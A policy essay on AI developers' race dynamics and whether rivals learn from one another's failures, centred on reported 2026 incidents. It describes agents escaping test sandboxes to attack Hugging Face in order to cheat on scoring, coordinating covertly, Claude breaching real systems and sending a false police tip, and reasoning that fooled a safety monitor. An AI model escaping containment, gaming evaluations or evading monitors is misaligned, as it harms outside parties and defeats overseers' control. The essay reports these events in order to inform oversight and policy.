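| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

The experts therefore rated competition about as severe as the most dangerous uses of AI, but less likely to cause a catastrophe. They also expected modest measures to cut that likelihood by more than half, a larger proportional fall than for the other three risks. They may have thought racing was relatively easy to restrain. Saeri and colleagues warn that a fall could partly reflect how high the original estimate was, but the original estimate for competitive dynamics was the lowest of the four. But the description of the measures was very brief, so one expert may have imagined mandatory testing and another an agreement to slow down.

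These figures shouldn't go straight into the formula for total risk. A cyberattack that cost $150 billion would count as a catastrophe in the study but could be recoverable. The risks also overlap, because a company in a hurry might be the one that releases a dangerous capability. Adding the percentages would therefore count some disasters twice.

The panel may also have been unusually worried. Many participants were volunteers, 79% came from Europe or North America, and each rated the severity of risks only in their own areas of expertise. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. Specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good records do. When all the experts chose their three biggest concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics didn't make the top five. The survey ended in November 2025, before the serious incidents of 2026, so the answers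 could be different now.

### No developer without rivals

Even perfect records of testing time wouldn't show how much competition had reduced it. Every leading developer has had close rivals since at least 2023, so there is no leading developer without that pressure to compare them with. The natural comparison, between OpenAI's testing of GPT-4 and its testing of o3, doesn't isolate the effect of competition because other things changed too. By 2025 OpenAI had more automated tests and more experience, and reasoning methods let it improve models without starting again each time. Some of the cut in testing time would probably have happened without competitors.

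Comparing companies doesn't isolate the effect of competition on testing. If Anthropic tests for longer than a rival, that could reflect its culture, its customers or the dangers of the particular model. A developer further behind may test less because it is desperate to catch up, or because its model is less dangerous. Hill and Stein had a better comparison in structural biology, where scientists with different reasons to publish first worked on many thousands of molecules. There are only a few leading AI developers, and all of them want to release good models early.

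The caution of 2026 is just as hard to interpret. OpenAI slowed down while competition was still intense, so competition doesn't rule out restraint. But its models had also become more dangerous, and its agents had attacked an outside company. Nobody can observe whether a sole developer would have stopped for six months after the same events, or been complacent and stopped for a week.

The margin also has to be large enough for the danger. If a company doubles its testing while the harm its model could do grows tenfold, its safety margin has grown by the earlier definition but may protect people less well than before. A smaller margin could have been enough in 2025, when OpenAI maintained that even its most advanced models weren't yet capable of severe harm in areas like biology and cybersecurity. If that was right, a short test was much less reckless then than it would be for Astra.

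Companies could publish more detailed records for each model, including when they finished the version they meant to release, when testers first got access, how many hours the testers spent and when customers could start using it. Researchers could then check whether companies shorten planned tests after a rival makes a surprise announcement. A pattern of sudden cuts would be hard to attribute to better automation, because testing software doesn't suddenly improve when a rival announces something.

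## Whether AI developers learned from one another's incidents in 2026

OpenAI became more cautious in the second half of 2026, partly because its own AI agents had attacked another company in July. (An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself, using software tools.) Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents too. These incidents are the closest thing so far to a real test of the second-chance argument, but none involved AGI. Several also happened before any company had disclosed an incident, so those can't show whether developers learned from a rival.

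### The attack on Hugging Face

In July a large group of OpenAI's agents was taking a difficult hacking test in what should have been a sealed environment. They found a way onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to cheat on the test. Dubach, relaying Hugging Face's timeline, writes that they entered the company's live systems on 11 July and that it cut them off on 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

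*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines a group of agents that set up a shared message board when they should have been working separately. The three investigators, two from METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. According to Greenblatt's summary, about 1,200 agents were involved. Within four hours the agents had a way to cheat on every task, and they then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it. The extra work was pointless because OpenAI's scorer didn't check what the agents thought it checked.

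Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own security alert came three days later. Its investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role the next day. An opinion post, *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, claims that OpenAI discloses things only when third parties force it to. The dates don't settle whether this is true, because OpenAI disclosed its role quickly, but Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement, so staying silent would have been risky.

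OpenAI missed earlier chances to prevent the Hugging Face attack. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) dates the first message between agents to 12 May and the first unintended internet access to 26 May. An internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity brought down an internal service. Security staff repaired it, closed the openings they knew about and let the tests resume, but by 8 July the agents were back on the internet. The leaders handling the July problem didn't grasp the importance of what the other team had seen in May. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI failed to act on. NASA had the same problem before *Challenger*. If one department can't learn from another at the same developer, we shouldn't be too confident that other developers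 will learn from that developer's failures.

The attack was easily survivable, which is the first condition of a second chance. Hugging Face shut the agents out after two days, and OpenAI could stop its tests and lock the responsible model away. An AGI might be much harder to stop. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal piece in Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

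### Who went looking for the same fault

Anthropic learned from OpenAI's incident almost immediately. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced it, Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests and began searching its records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives OpenAI's announcement as the reason for the search. By 24 July Anthropic had found three cases in which a version of its model Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems during a test, the earliest in April.

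Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the connection open. In the most damaging case, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, it published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic told the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it initially reached hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July and encouraged other AI developers to search their own records.

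This is very close to what the hopeful argument predicts. OpenAI announced a failure, and Anthropic checked for something similar within two days, found it and told everyone else. No victims had complained, so these breaches might have stayed hidden for much longer if OpenAI hadn't come forward. Anthropic started looking without a detailed account of OpenAI's failure. On 30 July it was still naming a different test from the one OpenAI later said its agents had been taking, and OpenAI didn't publish its full technical report until 26 August.

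The evidence for other developers is weaker. Meta disclosed an incident on 5 August, six days after Anthropic's appeal, but the timing alone doesn't show that the appeal prompted the disclosure. Google confirmed in September, after a press report, that it had had an incident in May, so it either hadn't found the incident by July or hadn't announced it. The Australian government learned in September that an AI agent had gained access to a Medicare portal in June. Neither the Google case nor the Medicare case clearly shows a rival's openness leading to prompt disclosure.

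Outside testers also supplied information. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the Institute had deliberately given it internet access. An accidentally open connection therefore could not fully explain Claude's behaviour.

### How long the incidents stayed hidden

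Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs and missed a fourth breach, from January. The company found it in August while gathering records for METR's outside investigation. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. This search found no other cases as serious as the four already known.

Less serious cases kept appearing. In October, Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reported that Claude had submitted real forms on public websites and worked around restrictions. One form was a false tip to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder. The police treated it as spam but called Anthropic's two-month delay in finding and reporting it "unacceptable". Claude also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department,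 according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*.

The next table gives the delays for the incidents with the clearest dates.

| Incident | Happened | Developer found it | Developer disclosed it | Event to discovery | Discovery to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | 9 days | 1 day |
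| First three Claude breaches | From April | 24 July | 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest | 6 days |
| Fourth Claude breach | January | August | 9 September | About 7 months | 1 to 6 weeks |
| Claude's false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 9 October | 10 weeks | 11 days |

Most of the delay came before discovery. The second condition of a second chance, that the others find out, was usually met late because A didn't know about its own incident, rather than because its managers kept it secret. A reporting law can't make a company report a breach it hasn't noticed. Google's case may be different, since about four months passed between its incident and its confirmation, and it isn't clear when the company found out.

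One partner built all the tests involved in Anthropic's four breaches. If anyone had noticed the open connection in January, Anthropic could have closed it before the April incident, and other developers might have checked their own tests six months before the attack on Hugging Face.

The number of disclosures is also a poor measure of how badly a company's models behave. A company that searches 481 million records will probably find more incidents than one that searches none, and Anthropic's list is long partly because it searched. If customers and regulators punish a company for a long list, its rivals have a reason not to search their own records.

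### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning whenever the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol and uses tools in reinforcement learning or a test. When the monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

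Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and, more briefly, its internal ones. It also stopped its riskier reinforcement-learning tasks for several weeks. By 31 August it had resumed both kinds of testing and most of the training, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes. A new monitor blocks a model's attempt to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked outside testers to do four things:

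- Check that the environment is sealed before each test.
- Make sure that somebody could actually solve the task.
- Tell the model what it must not touch.
- Watch the test as it happens.

Some of Anthropic's precautions came too early to count as learning from OpenAI. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work as part of an effort that began in April. In April it also froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems, including tasks that a model could pass by cheating. Anthropic does credit OpenAI's disclosure with prompting it to search its own records and to realise that it needed to make the test environments themselves harder to escape.

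Anthropic also used OpenAI's accident to test its own models, in simulated scenarios with elements of the attack on Hugging Face and the UK AI Security Institute's case. In a separate scenario, based on Anthropic's own incidents, the model could succeed only by going outside the limits of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The 30% rate is still alarming, but it is hard to interpret because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the scenario was simulated.

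The arrangements for outside investigators improved too. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI had limited METR and Redwood mainly to events between 7 and 13 July. That left out the warnings in May, which matter most for understanding why nobody stopped the agents sooner. A commenter on the report's LessWrong version wanted investigators to have the kind of access and independence that the NTSB has when it investigates transport accidents in the US. METR thinks a full investigation of causes could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In September, Anthropic agreed to an eight-week METR investigation, with an option to extend it. Investigators could see records from outside the incident periods, and employees could share confidential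 information with them. These terms were much better than those of the first investigation, though Anthropic may have wanted them even without OpenAI's example.

### The same blind spot

OpenAI and Anthropic both had monitoring that could have caught this behaviour, but neither company's fully covered the tests of its models' hacking ability. OpenAI was monitoring many of its main training runs and most internal use of its coding agents, but not the tests that led to the attack. It later found that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic had spent months strengthening its defences but admitted that it had overlooked tests, especially those run by outside partners. It monitored some risky tests as they happened but generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards.

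Both companies also ran these tests without the safeguards they provide to customers, to measure a model's full capabilities. Anthropic noted that a test with only fictional targets can seem low-risk. The two companies could have developed this weakness independently because they were doing the same job under similar pressures, which is one way a correlated failure can arise.

Incidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic also involved persistent models with impossible tasks, weak boundaries and nobody watching. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Two of Anthropic's first three incidents began when Claude couldn't reach the target it was meant to attack and found a real one instead. Shared suppliers could spread such faults further, since Meta and Google had a testing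 partner in common.

The incidents also differed in important ways. OpenAI's agents worked together and exploited previously unknown flaws to escape. Each of Anthropic's incidents involved a single instance of Claude with an open internet connection, and Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to hide what it had done. Closing Anthropic's open connection would not have stopped OpenAI's agents.

OpenAI's announcement was very useful to Anthropic because the two shared faults. Anthropic knew roughly what to look for and found it in two days. But Anthropic had already failed by then, since the earliest of its three breaches happened at least three months before the announcement. The delay was bearable only because the damage was limited and Anthropic could still investigate.

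### Getting the cause right

On 30 July Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. Claude repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the outside world was a simulation, and Anthropic took this as good evidence of what the model believed. Anthropic was also encouraged that its newest model had stopped once it recognised that its target was real.

By 9 September Anthropic had changed its mind about both. It reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident from different points, with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model generally continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributed the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing, and partly to recklessness. The newest model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued its attack most of the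 time when Anthropic reran that incident.

The first diagnosis was therefore too reassuring, like the committee's after the Comet crash near Elba. Anthropic also restarted its tests before publishing its full assessment and before METR had investigated. This was more defensible than putting the Comet back into service, because Anthropic had identified both alignment problems in outline by 31 August. Sealing a test environment can also prevent a repeat even if nobody knows why the model misbehaved.

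The underlying cause is still uncertain. Anthropic couldn't trace the biased reasoning to any one part of its training. To test whether flawed training could produce this sort of behaviour, it trained a model on 80 real tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its environment and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's public models didn't misbehave to the same degree. OpenAI found in its own records that elaborate cheating and unauthorised communication had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack. Given both companies' evidence, rewarding success on badly designed tasks probably makes models more willing to cheat, even when cheating means breaking into a system.

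That partial answer came about seven weeks after OpenAI's first announcement, roughly as long as the median leading model has kept its lead. Anthropic also found that one of its own monitors of models' written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic is trying to make its monitors less susceptible to such reasoning. OpenAI, this time the company in B's position, has the same reason to worry because its new precautions rely heavily on this kind of monitoring.

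### Whether the lessons held

On 20 September, two months after its first announcement, OpenAI had another incident, in which an agent in training got around limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had interacted in unintended ways with US government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau.

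The September incident is the best evidence against the view that developers learned from these incidents. OpenAI couldn't keep an agent off the internet, even though no other company knew as much about the July attack or had a stronger motive to prevent another. If a company can't reliably apply the lessons of its own accident after two months, its competitors will probably find it harder.

OpenAI responded much better the second time. The first time, nearly eight weeks passed between the first warnings in May and a serious investigation in July. In September it stopped the affected training run and reported the problem within five days. It also paused other training and testing that involved tools for its most capable models, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that month. OpenAI seems to have learned more about catching a failure early than about preventing one, which is valuable as long as failures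 develop slowly enough for people to interrupt them.

Anthropic's record after July is harder to judge. The company searched and found no further breaches as serious as the first four, but it had stopped many of the relevant tests for part of that time. The false police tip dates from 18 July, before OpenAI's announcement, so it doesn't show that Anthropic ignored the lesson. No one can count the accidents that the new precautions prevented.

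The companies' motive to be careful now comes partly from the US government, which in October told AI developers to notify anyone affected by their models and to fix the problems. But pressure to keep developing AI remains strong. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work after the incidents, but Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that "neither is stopping".

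Anthropic's models have been improving faster. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises a separate METR investigation, published on 5 November. Since October 2025 the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, and METR thinks AI itself accounts for most of the acceleration. Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August or September and a third in September or October. The company was already training later models while its researchers were working out why Mythos 5 had attacked real systems.

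## Safety policies that each answer supports

A policy can help developers apply the lessons of a failure in time, either by speeding up learning or by slowing down development. If first failures are usually recoverable, fast learning matters a great deal. If they usually aren't, the lessons come too late, and preventing or postponing the first dangerous attempt matters more. Some policies are useful in either case.

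| Policy | If first failures are usually recoverable | If they usually aren't |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and monitoring | Rivals can learn in time | Help only with the smaller failures that come first |
| Resilience | Limits the damage | Might make some failures recoverable |
| Keeping several developers | Preserves independent checks | Adds more chances of a fatal mistake |
| Merging them into one project | Gives up those checks | Reduces the hurry but concentrates power |
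| Slowing down together | Gives rivals time to apply the lesson | Gives the leader time to avoid the failure |
| Reducing the prize | Weakens the motive to hurry | Weakens the motive to hurry |
| A careful leader spending its lead on safety | Helps a little | Could decide the outcome |

### Making failures visible

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents promptly to the European Commission's AI Office. Such incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets deadlines for the initial report: two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, 10 for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.

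California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the developer sees an imminent danger of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. But the state keeps individual reports confidential and publishes only anonymised summaries, once a year from 2027. A rival that is seven weeks from releasing a similar model needs the information much sooner.

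California's definition also may not cover an event like the attack on Hugging Face. It covers a loss of control that kills or injures somebody, and the attack did neither. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

A 15-day deadline wouldn't have changed much in 2026. The 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, and developers were much slower to discover incidents than to disclose them. Requiring developers to search their test records regularly would therefore probably save more time than shortening the deadline.

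A company might still search badly for incidents to keep its list short. Lawmakers could weaken that incentive by requiring every company to do the same searches and reserving the largest penalties for incidents that a company hid or never looked for.

A report is more useful if officials have decided beforehand what they would do with it. IST's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with three researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a five-level warning scale for loss of control. At Level 3 several warning signs may have appeared together, but people can still intervene and correct the system. At Level 4 they may be losing that ability, because the system is hiding what it does or working against its safeguards. This is close to the line between recoverable and unrecoverable failures, and the researchers want policymakers to act before a system crosses it.

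They expect people to lose control gradually, which would leave time to use the scale. However, a system that hides well might look like Level 1 until it was too late. Even the attack on Hugging Face is hard to classify, because the agents did real harm and got around their restrictions, which suggests Level 4, but Hugging Face shut them out after two days. Officials won't be able to place every case on the scale, but using it would at least make them ask whether they can still reverse a failure.

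### Making failures survivable

In a July 2026 paper for RAND, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson argued that companies and countries should treat AI accidents as a normal part of life and prepare for them. Jackson takes the idea of a "normal accident" from Charles Perrow, who studied high-risk technologies. In a complicated system whose parts depend closely on one another, failures combine in ways that nobody foresees, so some accidents will happen however good the safety devices are. Companies are now putting unpredictable AI agents into systems like this. In a Deloitte survey that Jackson cites, only one in five companies already using AI said it had mature rules for autonomous agents.

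Jackson argues for safety by appealing to the desire to win, while most arguments appeal to caution. The first country or company to reach AGI gets benefits over many years, and accidents reduce them. Suppose A's AGI earns 100 a year and its accidents cost 40. B starts four months later and earns the same, but its accidents cost only 20 because it has better backups and limits what its agents can touch. B's total net earnings match A's 16 months after A started, then pull ahead. If B believes this, it has a commercial reason to study A's accidents.

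Resilience also helps when nobody has found the cause of a disruption. A hospital that can work for a week without its computers is safer whether the attacker is a criminal or an escaped AI.

But Jackson is writing about the middle ground between abundance and extinction, and his main examples of accidents fall well short of a national catastrophe. If an AGI takes permanent control, B will have no chance to overtake A later. People who fear this still have reason to want some resilience, because whether a failure is recoverable depends partly on how well the rest of the world can resist. In the worked example with two developers, making nearly all failures recoverable reduced the total risk far more than learning did. Nobody knows whether backups and emergency plans could achieve anything like that against a system cleverer than the people who made them.

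### One project or several

Having fewer competitors would probably make each of them more careful. In Gan's model, each lab accepts another month of delay only if that month lowers the cumulative hazard, meaning the danger added up over the whole takeoff period, by at least

*N* · *r* + *κ* · (*N* − 1) · *π*.

*N* is the number of labs, *r* is how much they discount the future each month, *π* is the share of the stakes that goes to the winner, and *κ* is how much an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning. With Gan's numbers, the month has to reduce cumulative hazard by 0.083 with three labs and by about 0.043 with two. For comparison, a cumulative hazard of 1.39 is a 75% chance of catastrophe. With a single lab, the same formula gives only 0.0025, so a lab with no rivals would choose the slow speed that the three labs would have chosen jointly.

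Merging all the American companies wouldn't produce that result, because the Chinese ones would remain. The best-known proposals for a national project also aren't meant to slow development. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that development would have to be fast and secret, so the public would have no say in it. The people in charge of a successful project would have unprecedented power at home, probably too much for democratic checks to restrain.

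A merger would also remove some useful independence. Anthropic searched its records in July because a competitor had announced a failure. A single project would have only its own staff to notice a problem, and no outside developer would have a nearly equal system to help contain it. The independence has some value, but less than it seems, because OpenAI and Anthropic shared a blind spot in 2026 even as separate companies.

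Supporters of a merger could reply that outside inspectors can replace rivals as a check. A joint project between several governments might have inspectors who were independent of its managers. But those governments would have to trust each other enough to build it, and if they did, they could probably agree to slow down without a merger.

If first failures are usually fatal, the safety case for merging the developers into one project is fairly strong, because a second developer's attempt is worth little and its presence makes the first hurry. If first failures are usually recoverable, losing the independent checks between developers would probably do more harm than ending the race would do good. In both cases, the danger of a small group seizing permanent power counts against a merger.

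### Slowing down together

Pacing is meant to give separate developers some of the caution of a single project. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. It does not ask for an immediate slowdown. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki.

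Amodei's September essay proposed three steps: embedded evaluators at each company, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. A company can take only the first step by itself, and Gan's calculations suggest that one lab slowing down alone achieves little. If one of three labs slows to the speed that all three would choose together, the other two still spend 35% of their computing power on capability research, down from 50%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that all three could achieve together.

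#### The White House Accord

President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

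By early December 2026 the Accord still consisted mainly of promises, but they now had dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the timetable that officials and companies agreed on 3 December:

- By 31 December 2026, the companies will form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how they will introduce internal controls.
- By 31 January 2027, they will have minimum standards for those controls, and they will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

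Gan points out that the Accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. If it led every lab to raise the share of computing power it spends on safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall from 75% to 54%. Adding a common speed limit would reduce it to 4%. The companies also don't have to publish their audit results, so if an auditor found a serious fault at A, B might never hear about it.

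#### The United States and China

In September the US and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). On 10 November, The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

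Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen nine days later. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi wanted the countries to coordinate to keep AI under human control. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). So the governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but not to slow down. The warnings could still be valuable, because a developer in one country might otherwise learn of a failure in the other only from rumours, though an alert wouldn't necessarily explain the cause.

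#### What the critics say

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define pacing as controlling when developers in a country, or worldwide, build AI above a specified level of capability. Supporters of pacing don't yet agree on what it would involve. Lifland and colleagues call their own proposals tentative and spent less than a week on them. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks governments will eventually try pacing and will adopt a flawed version if nobody has worked out a good one.

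The most common worry about slowing American companies down is that China would take the lead. Lifland and colleagues reply that a slowdown in the United States would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and less valuable secrets to steal. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely. Limits on American computing power or automated research would therefore erase much of the American lead, but probably not all of it.

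These are rough estimates, and Chinese companies might find their own methods if they could no longer follow the leader. But the objection holds only if China could keep going at nearly the same speed with less to copy. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that Beijing has dismissed the American calls for pacing as a "Cold War tactic", which makes a joint slowdown harder to negotiate.

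ChinaTalk also considers having companies wait longer before releasing finished models. This would probably preserve the American lead, since Chinese companies would have to wait longer for new models to learn from. But it wouldn't really pace development, because companies could keep improving their unreleased models and using them for research. Rivals would also know even less about how far ahead those companies were. The reasoning in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* implies that this secrecy would make a real slowdown harder to sustain.

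Pacing could also protect the companies already in front. If everyone slows down equally, the leader stays ahead, and an agreement among competitors to develop less looks a lot like a cartel. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of states and companies that would enforce standards to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. A company might join to avoid being shut out of profitable markets, which is what a newcomer would fear. A limit that applied only to the most capable models would spare most newcomers. Gan separates agreements on research speed and safety from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that exempting the first kind from competition law would be harmless.

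People who expect the first failure to be fatal may want much more than pacing. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed stopping the training of new frontier models for about ten years. Chip makers would switch from chips that can train such models to chips that are practical only for running existing ones. The proposal might be enforceable because a few companies have a near-monopoly on important parts of the supply chain, as two of the researchers explain in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

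Leicht thinks a pause would be a blunder, because development would later resume in a worse position. In Gan's model, for example, computing power keeps growing during a pause, so capability research can go faster afterwards. The chip proposal addresses this, since the world wouldn't stockpile new training chips during the pause. But it looks unlikely to be adopted, because neither government has been willing to impose even a modest slowdown.

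Pacing AGI development is worthwhile whether or not the first developer's failure matters less, but a ten-year stop is much harder to justify if people can usually recover from such a failure. They would give up a decade of benefits to avoid accidents they could have survived and learned from.

### Making victory worth less

Under a "windfall clause", developers promise in advance to give away a large share of any enormous profits from AI. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add this promise to the model in *Racing to the Precipice*. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level in that model is *Δ*/*e*, its advantage divided by its enmity towards its rivals. If the winner gives away a share *τ* of the prize, the enmity that matters falls to

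*e* · (1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τ* · *w*).

*w* measures how little the developers value the causes that receive the money, from 0 (as good as winning) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). Suppose *e* is 1 and the leader is 0.5 ahead, so its safety level is 0.5. If the winner gives away half the prize and *w* is 0.5, the leader's safety level rises to 0.75, and the risk of disaster falls from 50% to 25%. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.50 to 0.56 despite the donation, and the runner-up's rises from 0 to 0.19. But if the developers think the money is wasted (*w* = 1), the clause doesn't make them safer.

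A company might still prefer to let the others sign, so Bova and colleagues suggest a contract that takes effect only when every competitor has joined. They also find that companies would rarely want to withdraw after learning who was ahead. That is reassuring about the middle of the race, but it doesn't show what a company will do once it has won. Making the winner pay is harder, because a company with transformative AI might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

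If failures are recoverable, it also matters who gets the prize after an accident. In the modified version of the same model, the first mover was much more careful when it expected to lose the prize after a recoverable failure. A regulator could encourage this care by suspending sales after an accident until outside investigators had finished. But this would also give A a strong reason to hide its failure, so the rule would need the record searches and penalties for concealment described above.

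#### A race that defeats itself

Governments may care more about military power than profit, and a windfall clause doesn't address that motive. Katzke and Futerman instead try to show that winning wouldn't give governments what they want. They accept, for the sake of argument, that the first country with superintelligence could defeat even a nuclear power, and that other governments know this. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent then has a reason to attack the leader's data centres before the system is finished. If the winner's system escapes control, it is as dangerous to the winner's army as to anyone else's. If the system does obey, its controllers may no longer need their own citizens' consent.

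On this view, each government would prefer that nobody raced and races only because it expects the other to. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives similar warnings and adds that China doesn't yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If so, the United States could start the race it fears by trying to get ahead of China.

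James Fearon, in Kreps and colleagues' collection, doubts that even AGI could reliably destroy a nuclear rival's weapons, because nobody could test the attack properly and the defender could use decoys or move its weapons. This makes the argument about war less alarming and winning the race less valuable. But leaders act on what they believe, as Karl Mueller points out in the same collection, so a mistaken belief that AGI would be a decisive weapon could still start a race or a war.

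Katzke and Futerman's proposal depends on inspectors being able to recognise a superintelligence project, which they expect to look very different from civilian AI. Vaynman and Volpe think military and civilian AI are so entangled that inspectors would have to look into each country's military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe seem closer to the truth for now, because the companies trying to build AGI sell closely related models to ordinary customers. Kreps proposes going faster and more openly, to shorten the uncertain period in which governments might misjudge each other. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed makes developers cut corners. Kreps's proposal would also need the openness to last despite the competition, and companies' record of keeping their best models in-house isn't encouraging.

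### Staying ahead and spending the lead

All these policies need governments or competitors to cooperate. A careful developer could instead try to stay ahead and use its lead for extra safety work. The argument is that somebody will probably build AGI anyway, and the world is better off if that developer tests it properly. Very little matters more than who builds AGI first if first failures are usually unrecoverable. But if they are usually recoverable, a careful company can do much of its good from second place, by learning from the leader and helping to contain its mistakes.

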